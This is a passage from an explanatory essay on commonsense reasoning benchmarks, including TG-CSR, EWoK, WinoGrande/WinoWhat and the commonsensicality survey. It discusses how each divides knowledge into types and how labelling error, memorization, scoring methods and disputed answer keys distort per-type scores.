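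Training on temporal facts raised the SocialIQA score by 15.3 points, while training on lexical facts raised it by only 1.7. The amount of training can't explain the difference, since the model trained on taxonomic facts had the most questions of any single dimension and gained 4.9 points. Training on temporal facts alone also worked slightly better than training on all the facts together.

Ilievski and colleagues think the lexical result was poor because RoBERTa already had the knowledge. Before any extra training, it answered 90.1% of the lexical questions correctly but only 47.2% of the temporal ones. They attribute the low temporal score mostly to ATOMIC rather than to a large, specific weakness in temporal knowledge. ATOMIC supplied many of the temporal questions and produces harder questions than the other sources do.

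ATOMIC also makes the gain on SocialIQA hard to interpret. SocialIQA's questions are based on ATOMIC's relations, and ATOMIC's facts all belong to the temporal, desire/goal and quality dimensions, the three that helped most. Knowing what comes before and after an event may help a model reason about people, or practice on ATOMIC may just help with a test derived from it. Training one copy of the model on ATOMIC's temporal facts and another on ConceptNet's would help separate these explanations.

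Some of each gain probably came from the model learning how to handle multiple choice, rather than from new knowledge. Training on the 304 creation questions raised the CommonsenseQA score by 4.9 points, as much as training on the 107,861 lexical questions did. Knowing 304 facts about who makes what is unlikely to help a model answer that many extra questions.

The team also broke the results down by question type. On SocialIQA, training on the matching dimension usually helped, and almost no other dimension helped with questions about what people intended or what they had to do beforehand. The pattern was less consistent on CommonsenseQA, where antonym questions improved more after training on utility than after training on distinctness, the dimension that contains antonyms. A developer who responded to a low antonym score by adding antonyms to the training data would have chosen the less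 effective option.

Ilievski and colleagues suggest that the dimensions may not separate knowledge cleanly. They assigned each relation to only one dimension but warned that this would not always fit. For example, ConceptNet's "at location" relation covers both butter in a refrigerator and Boston in Massachusetts, and the second is arguably also a part-whole fact.

The utility copy could also have led on antonyms simply because it was better at the test. It had three times as many training questions as the distinctness copy and the highest overall score on CommonsenseQA. Some types in the breakdown also have as few as 20 questions, so a single answer changes the score by five percentage points.

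### Gordon and Hobbs: a list from the study of planning

A list made from existing sources can't include a type of knowledge that nobody thought to record. Ilievski and colleagues acknowledge that they assume their sources are broad enough, and they suspect that relational-other contains further dimensions. Some years earlier, Andrew Gordon and Jerry Hobbs, who write formal theories of everyday reasoning, tried to work out what a complete list would have to cover before filling in any of it.

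They started from planning, because people's strategies for getting what they want rely on a very wide range of assumptions. Gordon collected 372 strategies from ten fields, including business, warfare, education and cellular immunology, where the "planner" is a cell. One came from a concert pianist who memorised difficult passages by watching the movement of the hands instead of relying on how the keys felt. A general version of this strategy, with no mention of pianos or hands, still needs the concepts of paying attention, monitoring a performance and remembering.

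Written out in this way, the 372 strategies used 8,844 concepts. Merging duplicates and synonyms left 988, which Gordon and Hobbs clustered into 48 "representational areas":

- Eight areas, with 189 concepts, cover basics such as time, space, events and physical entities.
- Ten areas, with 164 concepts, concern agents and what they do, including communication and organisations.
- Thirty areas, with 635 concepts, concern the mind, from emotions and goals to the ways plans fail.

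So almost two thirds of the concepts are about mental life, which takes up one dimension and parts of two others in the knowledge-graph list. Much of the difference arises because strategies are about people trying to achieve something, while many knowledge graphs record what words mean and what kinds of things exist.

Gordon and Hobbs also began with examples, so the two lists do not divide neatly into theory and data. Their examples had gaps, and all 372 strategies together yielded only three concepts to do with memory. To fill gaps like this one, their team searched large collections of English text for the distinctions people make when they talk about remembering and forgetting.

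### TG-CSR: nine of the 48 areas

In *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (2022), Santos, Shen and colleagues built a test called TG-CSR on this theory. They kept nine areas: time, space, physical entities, world states, values and quantities, activities, goals, scheduling and emotions. They say they chose the first eight because agreement among labellers was high. They added emotions because they wanted at least one psychological or social area.

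The reason doesn't fit physical entities very well. In an earlier experiment, five researchers rated how well 200 sentences fitted the eight basic areas. They agreed fairly well about time, space and events, but physical entities was among the three areas they disagreed about most. The selection also took areas about the mind from a majority of the theory's list, 30 of 48, to a minority, three of nine.

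| | Physical | Temporal | Social | Causal | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 dimensions | Split, mainly across spatial, part-whole, quality and utility | Temporal | Split across desire/goal, temporal and quality | Part of temporal | Comparative |
| Gordon and Hobbs's 48 areas | Physical entities, space and others | Time, scheduling and others | Many areas, including emotions and reasoning about other agents | Explanations and thinking about states of the world | Similarity comparison |
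| TG-CSR's nine categories | Physical entities, space | Time, scheduling | Emotions, goals | None | None |

Gordon and Hobbs do have an area for comparison, but it covers what people know about comparing, for instance that someone might notice a similarity between two problems. The Com2Sense comparison scenario requires the model to compare two things itself.

Each TG-CSR question belongs to a short story and comes with a set of possible answers, each of which the model has to accept or reject. In one story, Chloe is planning a trip to Europe with friends who have always thought about visiting places such as Paris and London. One question asks how Chloe felt after removing the destinations in France. The candidate answers are feelings such as "sad", "excited" and "angry", so it counts as an emotions question.

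Throughout the test, a question's category depends on the type of its answer. Santos and colleagues adopted this rule after long discussions about time, activities and scheduling. The answer to a question about when to do something might be "10:00 AM", which is a time, or "after eating breakfast", which is an activity. They present the rule only as a way to sort questions consistently.

But it labels the answer, not the knowledge needed to reach it. Working out that Chloe was sad requires knowing that Paris is in France and that people mind losing things they had looked forward to. A model that is weak on geography could therefore lose points on emotions.

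The 2022 paper shows another reason a model can score low. T0++, a model with 11 billion parameters, scored an F1 of 0.603, compared with 0.799 for people. Three related models scored between 0 and 0.15, below the 0.35 expected from random guessing. Santos and colleagues found that the models tended to reject answers, and a model that never accepts a correct answer gets an F1 of 0. When T0++ wrote its own answers, many were sensible. For example, it said that Chloe was "upset", which was not on the list. These results are not good evidence that the models are weak in common sense, let alone in one category of it.

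The finished test has four stories, each with two to five questions per category, so no category can have more than 20 questions (Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues, 2023, *TG-CSR*). Six annotators, all from the organisations behind the research, decided which answers were right. Basing the categories on a theory can guarantee that the test covers time, but people still have to write good questions about it. One of the time questions is about how many days ahead the weather service typically issues a hurricane warning, which someone in Norway might reasonably not know.

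### EWoK: domains from research on human cognition

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2025) takes its types from the kinds of knowledge that matter when people build mental models of the world. EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 domains. Each item tests a particular concept, such as helping or deceiving in the social domains and left or right in the spatial one.

A model has to match a sentence with the context that makes it plausible. In a new example in the same style, the two contexts are "The bakery is to the left of the bank" and "The bakery is to the right of the bank", and the sentence "The bank is to the right of the bakery" fits only the first. The researchers can swap in other objects, people and places while keeping the concept the same, which helps to show whether a model has trouble with "left" or with the particular things named in the sentence.

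Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. All did worse than people, and their scores varied a great deal by domain. They were best at social interactions and social properties, and worst at physical and spatial relations.

This is better evidence of uneven ability than most, because the items share a format and the names in them can be varied. Ivanova and colleagues designed EWoK to separate knowledge of concepts from knowledge of which words go together, but word associations may still help models more in some domains than in others. "Helped" tends to appear near words such as "grateful", which gives a model a clue even if it has little idea of what helping is. Word associations are much less useful for telling "left" from "right", because the two appear near almost the same words.

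### What should a list of types follow?

Santos and colleagues argue that without a theory it is hard to show that a test covers common sense, or even the part of it named in the test's title. Their example is SocialIQA, which is supposed to test social interactions but draws on a wide range of poorly defined abilities. Someone would have to read thousands of its questions to find out what it measures. Starting from a theory also makes omissions visible, since anyone can look up the 39 areas that TG-CSR leaves out.

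Ilievski and colleagues doubt that anyone can set the boundaries in advance. What counts as common knowledge depends on people's circumstances, which vary too much for an abstract rule, so they prefer to derive types from what they can observe. This also gives every dimension a supply of facts, so they could train a model on each of the 12 in their merged graph and see what changed, which would be impossible for an area with no facts. The drawback is that the list reflects the interests of whoever built the databases.

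Research on cognition is a third starting point for dividing commonsense into types, and the only one of the three that gives a reason to expect separate abilities, at least in people. But core knowledge theory, one such source, leaves out most learned customs, and its divisions may not hold in a language model.

Some recent tests do not try to settle how commonsense should be divided into types. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026), a test for models that control robots, has seven categories that its designers call a practical set, not a universal taxonomy. They use the categories to choose tasks and analyse errors, which is easier than classifying all of commonsense.

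*mSCoRe* (2025) combines an earlier account of commonsense knowledge with a list of reasoning skills from Wikipedia. It labels each step in a model's reasoning rather than the whole question, so a question about Chloe's trip could involve a spatial step and then a social one. It classifies temporal reasoning as a way of thinking, alongside analogy and probability, whereas Com2Sense classifies time as a subject.

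*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of reasoning about pictures, sorts its 522 tasks mainly by what the picture leaves out. If the missing piece is an earlier or later moment, or the mechanism that connects the two, the task belongs to a single domain for time and cause. A model gets one combined score for time and cause on that domain's 134 tasks.

These choices affect what a reader can learn from a low score. A model that is bad at causal reasoning but otherwise competent will get a low causal score on Com2Sense. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, or any test that used the 13 dimensions, the same weakness would lower the temporal score instead. TG-CSR has no separate causal score, so the weakness would lower the scores for whichever categories included causal questions.

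## WinoWhat: sorting an existing test by type

Santos and colleagues wrote new questions to fit a list of types. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) took the easier approach of adding type labels to the questions in WinoGrande, a test that was already widely used.

Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. Here is a new pair in the same format, with "boots" and "sandals" as the options:

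- Priya wore the boots instead of the sandals because the _ were waterproof.
- Priya wore the boots instead of the sandals because the _ were leaky.

Changing one word changes the answer from boots to sandals. The format comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written sentences in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. By 2019 language models were getting about 90% right on a version of it. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the sentences.

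They paid crowd workers to write about 38,000 new pairs, each about two people or two objects, and then filtered out sentences with giveaway patterns. RoBERTa turned each sentence into an embedding, and 64 simple classifiers predicted the answers from the embeddings alone. The team discarded sentences that the classifiers got right at least three quarters of the time, and repeated the process until few such sentences remained. This left 12,282 sentences, including a validation set of 1,267 with public answers and a test set of 1,767 with private ones. People got 94.0% of the test set right, and the best model, a version of RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande, got 79.1%.

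*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) points out that word associations are still enough to solve many of the sentences that passed the filter. In *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025) translated the test set and found 89 sentences (about 5%) that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

### One format for every type

Gevers and colleagues object to the alternative of comparing a model's scores on separate tests of physical, social and temporal common sense, because such tests differ in format as well as subject. For example, Physical IQA, a test about using everyday objects, has two options per question, while SocialIQA has three. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions on each test and guesses the rest would score about 80% on Physical IQA and 73% on SocialIQA. The seven-point gap would come entirely from the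 number of options.

Labelling one test removes that problem, but the types can still differ in other ways. Since WinoGrande's writers described either two people or two objects, a social sentence usually offers two first names and a physical one offers two nouns. A noun like "boots" hints at what is likely to be waterproof, but names like "Priya" and "Anna" give no such hint, so the model has to keep track of who did what. A low social score could therefore come from losing track of the names.

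### Labels from GPT-4o

Gevers and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write out the reasoning steps for each validation sentence. The larger GPT-4o then used the sentence and the steps to assign each sentence one or more of five types: physical, social, numerical, temporal and spatial. The physical and social groups were much larger than the other three.

Some sentences are hard to assign to a type on the list. Ojastu and colleagues discuss one in which the reader must decide whether a city dweller or a desert dweller would find a cactus in the yard normal. A labeller could call it spatial because it concerns places, or physical because a cactus is an object, but it mainly requires knowing where cacti grow. The best-known Winograd sentence, in which a trophy is too large for a suitcase, is also hard to classify because it concerns both the sizes of two objects, which sounds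 physical, and whether one fits inside the other, which sounds spatial.

To check the labels, one of the authors sorted 100 sentences by hand. The author and GPT-4o agreed on 83% of the yes-or-no decisions about whether a type applied. That sounds better than it is, because two labellers agree often by chance when a type is rare. If each of them marks a random 10% of sentences as temporal, they will agree on 82% of sentences, mostly because both said no. Kappa corrects for this:

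kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gevers and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.64, which corresponds to 83% agreement if about 53% is expected by chance. By type, kappa was 0.72 for temporal, 0.68 for social, 0.63 for physical, 0.59 for spatial and 0.58 for numerical. With only 100 sentences, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.16, so the order of the types may be due to chance.

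Agreement of 0.64 is conventionally considered substantial, though Singh and colleagues reported 0.989 for Com2Sense, whose writers had a type in mind from the start. The WinoWhat figure compares one person's labels with one model's, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree. Some of the disagreement may come from vague types rather than from mistakes by GPT-4o. Gevers and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong and recommend correcting them by hand before drawing more detailed conclusions.

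### How wrong labels change the scores

Suppose two types have the same number of sentences, and a model's true scores are 80% on one and 60% on the other. If the labeller swaps 20% of the sentences between them, the scores become:

- first type: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 76%
- second type: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 80 = 64%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. In general, swapping a share *e* of the sentences multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e*. In this simple case, kappa between the labels and the true types is also 1 − 2*e*, so kappa is the fraction of the gap that remains. A kappa of 0.64 would shrink a real gap of 20 points to about 13. WinoWhat's types overlap and differ in size, so the formula is only a rough guide to its scores.

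Labelling errors affect small types more than large ones. If a test has 600 physical sentences and 100 temporal ones, and a labeller wrongly marks 5% of the physical sentences as temporal, the temporal group will have 130 sentences, of which 30, or 23%, don't belong there.

Labelling errors can create gaps between types' scores if they depend on how hard the sentences are, whereas random errors hide gaps. Suppose a model scores 70% on 100 physical sentences and 70% on 100 temporal ones, and the labeller mislabels as physical 20 temporal sentences that the model gets wrong. The temporal score rises to 70 out of 80, or 88%, and the physical score falls to 70 out of 120, or 58%. This example is extreme, but a milder version is plausible in WinoWhat. If GPT-4o-mini misunderstood a sentence, its reasoning steps could have led GPT-4o to the wrong label, and other models may well find the same sentences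 hard.

### The label that fitted every sentence

Gevers and colleagues began with a sixth type, causal, but dropped it because every sentence received the label. They mention that an earlier study, *WinoWhy* (Zhang, Zhao and Song, 2020), had the same problem. Zhang, Zhao and Song asked crowd workers to explain why the answer to each of the 273 original Winograd sentences was right, kept the 992 explanations that at least four out of five checkers found reasonable, and had workers sort these by the type of knowledge involved. Workers were supposed to label an explanation causal if it involved one event helping to bring about another, but they tended to call every explanation causal, on the grounds that any reason for an answer "causes" the decision to choose it.

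The two studies probably had different problems. The workers in *WinoWhy* confused causes in the world with reasons for a decision. "Ice is cold" describes a property of ice, even when somebody uses it to justify an answer, and clearer instructions might have prevented the confusion. In WinoWhat, the causal label seems to fit the sentences. Priya wears the boots because they are waterproof, and the trophy stays out of the suitcase because it is too large. Winograd sentences typically describe a situation and then add something that explains it or follows from it, and this link lets a reader fill the blank.

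If every sentence is causal, the causal score is the same as the total score. A model that was bad at causal reasoning would do badly on all five remaining types and look weak in general. Even careful labeling therefore can't make WinoGrande separate a specific causal weakness from low general ability.

The result also raises doubts about the causal dimension in Com2Sense, which labels each sentence as either causal or comparison, never both. Comparing pushing a wheelbarrow over pavement with pushing it over dry sand requires causal knowledge, since sand gives way under the wheel. A labeller who could choose both labels might well have done so. If so, the causal score covers only the sentences that are explicitly about a cause and leaves out many others that require causal knowledge.

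It doesn't follow that causal reasoning isn't a separate ability. Every question on a written history exam requires reading, so the exam can't produce a separate reading score, but reading is still a different skill from knowing history. An examiner could measure its effect by making the wording harder while keeping the history the same. A purpose-built test can vary the causal demand in a similar way. Take these three sentences, in which the answer is always Ivan:

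- Ivan's train leaves at 7:00 and Pavel's leaves at 9:00, so the earlier train is the one for _.
- Ivan's train leaves at 7:00 and Pavel's leaves at 9:00, so _ set the earlier alarm.
- Ivan's train leaves at 7:00 and Pavel's leaves at 9:00, so _ was yawning by early evening.

The first only requires comparing times. The second adds one causal step, from the train to the alarm, and the third adds several. If a model's accuracy fell along the series, the subject of the sentences could not explain the drop. The designers would also need a control series with extra steps that aren't causal, such as more times to compare, because longer reasoning of any kind tends to be harder.

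An older test, COPA, tests causal reasoning directly. Each of its 1,000 questions gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the model picks the more plausible one. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 86.4% when trained only on COPA and 90.6% when trained on WinoGrande first. The gain would make sense if WinoGrande involves a lot of causal reasoning, though it surprised the researchers because the two tasks look so different. They also warn that gains like this may come partly from accidental patterns that the tests share.

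### Different models, different weak types

Without the causal label, Zhang and colleagues had six types left: property, object, eventuality (events and states), spatial, quantity and others. Their scores hardly support their conclusion that spatial questions were the hardest for most models. Spatial scores were the lowest of the six types for only one of the 16 systems they tested, and the highest for two others. The quantity scores are especially rough because they come from only 20 questions.

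WinoWhat's agreement figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 78.72% raw agreement on the types and a kappa of 0.804, but kappa subtracts chance agreement, so it should not be higher than raw agreement. With six types, the standard kappa for 78.72% agreement is at most about 0.74.

Gevers and colleagues tested ten open models from Meta's Llama 2 and OPT families and Google's Gemma 2 family. They date from 2022 to 2024 and are far weaker than current models. The table gives accuracy for four of the models, first on the original sentences and then on reworded versions. Guessing would score 50%.

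| | Llama 2 70B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | OPT 66B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 78% → 70% | 74% → 68% | 66% → 56% | 69% → 58% |
| Physical | 77% → 73% | 74% → 68% | 74% → 59% | 73% → 61% |
| Social | 79% → 68% | 73% → 67% | 60% → 54% | 66% → 55% |
| Numerical | 79% → 69% | 75% → 62% | 69% → 51% | 68% → 57% |
| Spatial | 75% → 70% | 78% → 69% | 78% → 62% | 67% → 61% |
| Temporal | 79% → 74% | 74% → 71% | 67% → 54% | 66% → 57% |

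On the original sentences, the easiest type was physical for all four OPT models and spatial for the two larger Gemma models, while the three Llama 2 models had no consistent easiest type. If a type were hard only because its sentences were badly written, it should have been hard for every family, so these differences are some evidence of uneven ability. The evidence is weak because Llama 2 70B's five scores lie within four points of each other, and a score near 78% has a margin of error of about four points even with 400 sentences.

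Gemma 2 27B scored 18 points lower on social sentences than on spatial ones, which is the largest gap in the table and the least trustworthy. The model's total was below those of the 2B and 9B models in the same family, and Google had reported 83.7% for it on WinoGrande. Llama 2 70B, by contrast, came within about two points of Meta's own figure. Something about how the 27B model ran in this experiment may have lowered its scores, and such a fault might not affect all types equally, so the gap may not reflect a specific social weakness.

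### The same sentences, reworded

Gevers and colleagues reworded each sentence to put the blank at the end. The sentence about Priya might become "Priya wore the boots instead of the sandals because the waterproof pair was the _." The researchers used five language models to generate versions, chose the best, and edited 433 of those. Three of the researchers then checked a sample of 100, and all three accepted 85. They checked the grammar and the position of the blank, but not whether people still found the answer obvious.

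All ten models did worse on the reworded sentences, by about nine points on average, and no type of commonsense consistently avoided the drop. The only scores that rose were three spatial and temporal ones from the two smallest OPT models, which were scoring close to chance anyway. The published conference paper gives the same scores as the earlier preprint.

Rewording the sentences also changed which type scored lowest. On the original sentences, temporal was the lowest type, or tied for lowest, for all four OPT models. On the reworded ones, temporal was never the lowest, and social was the lowest for three of the four. Moving the blank should not remove a weakness in reasoning about time, so OPT's low temporal scores were probably due more to the wording of the original sentences than to such a weakness.

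The researchers had also dropped 82 faulty sentences and 22 doubtful ones from the reworded set, but this can't explain the fall. Even if Llama 2 70B had answered all 104 correctly in the original test, its score on the rest would have been about 76%, still well above 70%.

### Memory or scoring?

Models might do better on the original sentences because they saw them in training. Gevers and colleagues could not search the training data of the ten models, so they searched public data for two older model families. They found no WinoGrande validation sentences in the data for Pythia, but Pythia 12B still fell from 63% to 52% on the paraphrases. In RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the data for the first Llama models, they found 22 sentences, mostly quoted in academic papers. The Llama models did not do significantly better on those 22, but a check with so few sentences could easily miss a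 modest effect.

WinoWhat also reworded 100 sentences from the original Winograd set, much of which has circulated online for years, and 100 from WinoGrande's private test set. Average accuracy across the ten models fell by 24 points on the Winograd sentences and by nine on the private ones. Memorization may well have inflated the original Winograd scores. But the nine-point fall on the private sentences matches the fall on WinoGrande's public validation set, so memorization probably explains little of the drop on WinoGrande.

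The scoring method is a more serious confound, as Gevers and colleagues point out. For the original sentences, they put each option in the blank and compared how probable the model found the words after it, such as "were waterproof". In the reworded sentences nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. They consider this a more direct test of which option the model prefers, but it also favours options that are common or short. A two-word option such as "baby bottle" tends to score lower than "toy" because the probabilities of its two words are multiplied together. The original method avoids this problem because it scores the same words for both options.

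So the nine-point fall could come from the rewording, the scoring or both. Gevers and colleagues plan a third version that rewords the sentences without moving the blank, so they could keep the original scoring.

Two of them, Gevers and Daelemans (2026), have since removed part of the confound in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by scoring both versions the same way, by the probability of the answer options, adjusted for length. They tested 23 models, including the somewhat newer Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and did the same for three other commonsense tests and their revised versions. WinoWhat was the only revision that clearly changed the ranking of the models, though the revisions in general predicted results on other tasks no better than the originals did. The change in ranking suggests that the rewording matters even when the scoring is the same. It could also be partly noise, because when a harder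 test pushes many models towards 50%, small chance differences are enough to reorder them.

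## How far people agree on physical and social common sense

WinoWhat's kappa measures whether labellers agree on a sentence's type, not whether people agree on the right answer. Agreement on the answer is more basic, because something violates common sense only if people share the belief it conflicts with. If people agree less about social questions than about physical ones, more of the social answers in a test will be open to dispute, and a model can lose points on them without having missed anything obvious.

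*A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) measured agreement on common sense by collecting 4,407 short claims and counting how many people agreed with each one. This method makes no assumption about who is sensible, so it avoids the circularity of the usual definition, under which common sense is what sensible people believe and sensible people are those who have common sense.

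| Source | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for a claim about a given subject | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1." |
| Books of aphorisms | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone." |
| ATOMIC | 697 | "If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max." |
| Campaign emails from US elections | 668 | "Access to healthcare should be available for all without worry of debt." |
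| People asked to complete a sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat." |
| ConceptNet | 581 | "A ball is round." |
| News media | 290 | "A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened." |

The raters were 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 50 randomly chosen claims, and each claim had about 23 raters. They said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

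### Scoring a claim and scoring a person

Whiting and Watts combine the answers to the two questions into a score they call commonsensicality. For a claim, it is calculated like this:

- consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|
- awareness = share who correctly predict the majority's answer
- commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. A claim that everyone rejects therefore has as much consensus as one that everyone accepts. Because the two parts are multiplied, a claim scores well only if both are high.

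Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, work through the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of its 22 raters, 19 agreed with it, so consensus is 2 × (19/22 − 0.5), or 0.73. Twenty-one thought most others would agree, so awareness is 0.95. Together these give the claim a score of 83%. Consensus was only 0.14 for "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which 12 of 21 raters agreed with.

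A person's score also combines consensus, the share of claims on which their answer matches the majority's, and awareness, the share on which they correctly predict the majority's answer. The median person scored 79.4% and the median claim 70.1%.

### Physical claims and social claims

People agreed most on plain, factual claims about the physical world. *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Liu's (2024) seminar slides on the study, lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. According to *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from CSSLab, the laboratory where Whiting and Watts work, people also overestimated how many others would agree with religious claims, but their guesses about technical claims were almost perfect on average.

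Mechanical Turk workers also labelled 1,468 of the claims physical and the other 2,939 social. The median score was 78.1% for physical claims and 66.5% for social ones. Nguyen and colleagues label these figures as medians for people, but they are probably medians for claims, because the overall figure in the same row, 70.1%, is their median for claims.

These scores are easier to interpret as shares of people. If we assume that awareness is 90% for both types, the physical score of 78.1% means that about 84% of people side with the majority, and the social score of 66.5% means that about 75% do. About one person in four would dispute the majority's answer on a typical social claim, compared with about one in six on a typical physical claim.

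That difference probably overstates the problem for most tests of common sense. The social group includes political slogans and aphorisms about justice, which a sensible designer would leave out of a test with right and wrong answers. Its definition also covers anything of human origin, and one of the examples is that a week has seven days. Hardly anyone would dispute that, or that it is odd to congratulate a widow at a funeral. Designers can find social questions with firm answers, but they have to reject more candidates to do so.

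### Beliefs that people hold in common

Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs a whole group shares. A population has *pq* common sense if at least a fraction *p* of its members give the same answers on at least a fraction *q* of the claims. Their answers have to match both on what they believe and on what they think others believe.

Calculating this requires everyone's answers to every claim, which would be about nine million ratings, but Whiting and Watts had 102,300. They trained a statistical model to predict the rest, then looked for the largest groups of people with matching answers on a selection of 50 claims. By Liu's reading, about 8% of people shared the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody shared the same answers on half of them. These figures are probably too high, because the model's predictions tended to overstate agreement.

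Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities, though. If 84% of people side with the majority on each claim, independently of their other answers, only 12% will side with it on all 12 claims, and about 1% on all 25. An answer key only requires agreement on one question at a time, which is a much weaker condition, so the *pq* result doesn't show that most commonsense answers are in dispute. It does suggest that very few people would agree with every answer on a long test, which is one reason not to expect a perfect score from a person or a model.

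### Language models as survey respondents

Nguyen and colleagues gave 35 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5, the same 4,407 claims and the same two questions. They scored each model as if it were another person in the survey. To compare a model with a particular person, they used only the 50 claims that the person had rated.

The models averaged 71.9%, and 25 of the 35 ranked below the median person. The best was Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from Mistral AI, which scored 82.3% and beat 64.5% of people. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size came with an average gain of 8.6 points, but some small models did better than famous large ones.

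| | All claims | Physical | Social | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 82.3% | 85.8% | 80.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024) | 80.6% | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.4% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 75.7% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 5.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75.4% | 79.1% | 73.6% | 5.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 61.5% | 66.6% | 59.0% | 7.6 |

Physical scores were higher than social ones for 32 of the 35 models, and the average gap across all 35 was about four points. This is no evidence of a specific weakness in social common sense, because people also disagree more about the social claims than the physical ones. On the rough figures above, a randomly chosen person would match the majority on 84% of physical claims and 75% of social ones, a gap of nine points, which is larger than the models' gap. On EWoK, where each question is meant to have one clear answer, models did best in the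 social domains.

The majority view is also less certain for social claims. If 55% of the population agrees with a claim, a majority of a 23-person sample will reject it about three times in ten. A model that correctly gave the population's majority view would then be marked wrong. This almost never happens for a claim that 85% accept.

The overall scores are also hard to interpret because a model may disagree with a claim for reasons that have little to do with common sense. GPT-4o rejected the claim that people open a window when they feel hot, saying that some people use a fan or air conditioning. It treated a loose generalisation as a claim about everyone, which few people would do in conversation, but it clearly had the relevant knowledge about why people open windows.

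Changing the instructions also made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an independent participant in an academic survey and should ignore what the researchers might want to hear, its score rose from 75.2% to 81.3%. The same instructions lowered GPT-3.5's score from 76.8% to 63.7%. Both shifts are bigger than most of the gaps between physical and social scores.

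Agreement with a majority also differs from accuracy on a test with fixed answers. Mistral-7B scored 19 points below GPT-4o on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test based on simple science facts, but five points above it on commonsensicality. Nguyen and colleagues cite such results as a reason to doubt tests with a single answer key. A critic could reply that many of the claims in their study are opinions, and that a model doesn't lack common sense because it disagrees with an American majority about charter schools or the meaning of life.

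They also tested whether models reproduce how divided people are. If a model answers "yes" to a claim with a probability of 0.7, they treat it as a population in which 70% agree, and calculate the claim's commonsensicality in that imaginary population. The best models' scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between two random halves of the human sample was 0.60, and GPT-4o's correlation with the human scores was 0.13. Many models answered almost every question with a probability close to 0 or 1, so their answers could hardly show which claims were more disputed. This would also make it hard for a test designer to use a model to find the doubtful questions.

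### Disputed answer keys

People sometimes dispute the official answers to commonsense questions, even in tests that were supposed to have clear ones. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answer options were for 250 questions from two existing tests. For more than 20% of the questions, the option people rated most plausible was not the official answer.

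This doesn't mean that a fifth of the official answers are wrong, because each question had 20 ratings spread over all its options, and a wrong option could come out ahead by chance when two were close. But when Palta and colleagues read the disputed questions, they found that more of them were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Language models had low accuracy on these questions, and their results varied a lot.

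Outsiders can't check how far people disagree about the answers in most commonsense tests, because separate answers from several people haven't been published. In some papers, it isn't clear whether more than one person labelled each question. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) therefore had to collect new labels for *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. They studied how far human labellers differ on the same questions, and how much this changes the scores and ranking of AI systems.

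"Noise" in the audit's title is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. A labeller may be tired, misread a sentence or have a stricter idea of what counts as plausible. Nguyen and colleagues accept that labels are noisy but argue that people also hold conflicting beliefs about what is obvious. Adding more labellers averages out random slips, but if 40% of people think that a guest should arrive ten minutes late, it won't remove that disagreement.

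Santos and colleagues published the separate labels of all six TG-CSR annotators, so anyone can work out whether they agreed less about emotions than about time or space. The annotators were insiders and probably agree more than the public would, but a difference between categories would still be informative.

A small difference in disputed answers can produce a noticeable gap between types. Suppose that people dispute 5% of the physical answers in a test and 15% of the social ones. A model with sound common sense gets every undisputed question right and agrees with the key on half of the disputed ones. Its scores are:

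- physical: 95 + 0.5 × 5 = 97.5%
- social: 85 + 0.5 × 15 = 92.5%

The model is equally good at both, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the answer key. In general, the gap equals the difference between the two shares of disputed answers times the fraction of disputed answers that the model rejects.

As on Com2Sense, disputed answers matter most when models score about as well as people do. Scores above that level can be suspicious. To get 98% on the social questions in this example, a model would have to match the answer key on 13 of every 15 disputed answers. It might have learned the test writers' habits or been trained on the answers.

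One check is to give the test to people who did not help write the answer key and report their scores by type. If they also score 97.5% and 92.5%, the gap between the model's two scores needs no further explanation.

### Keeping only the questions people agree on

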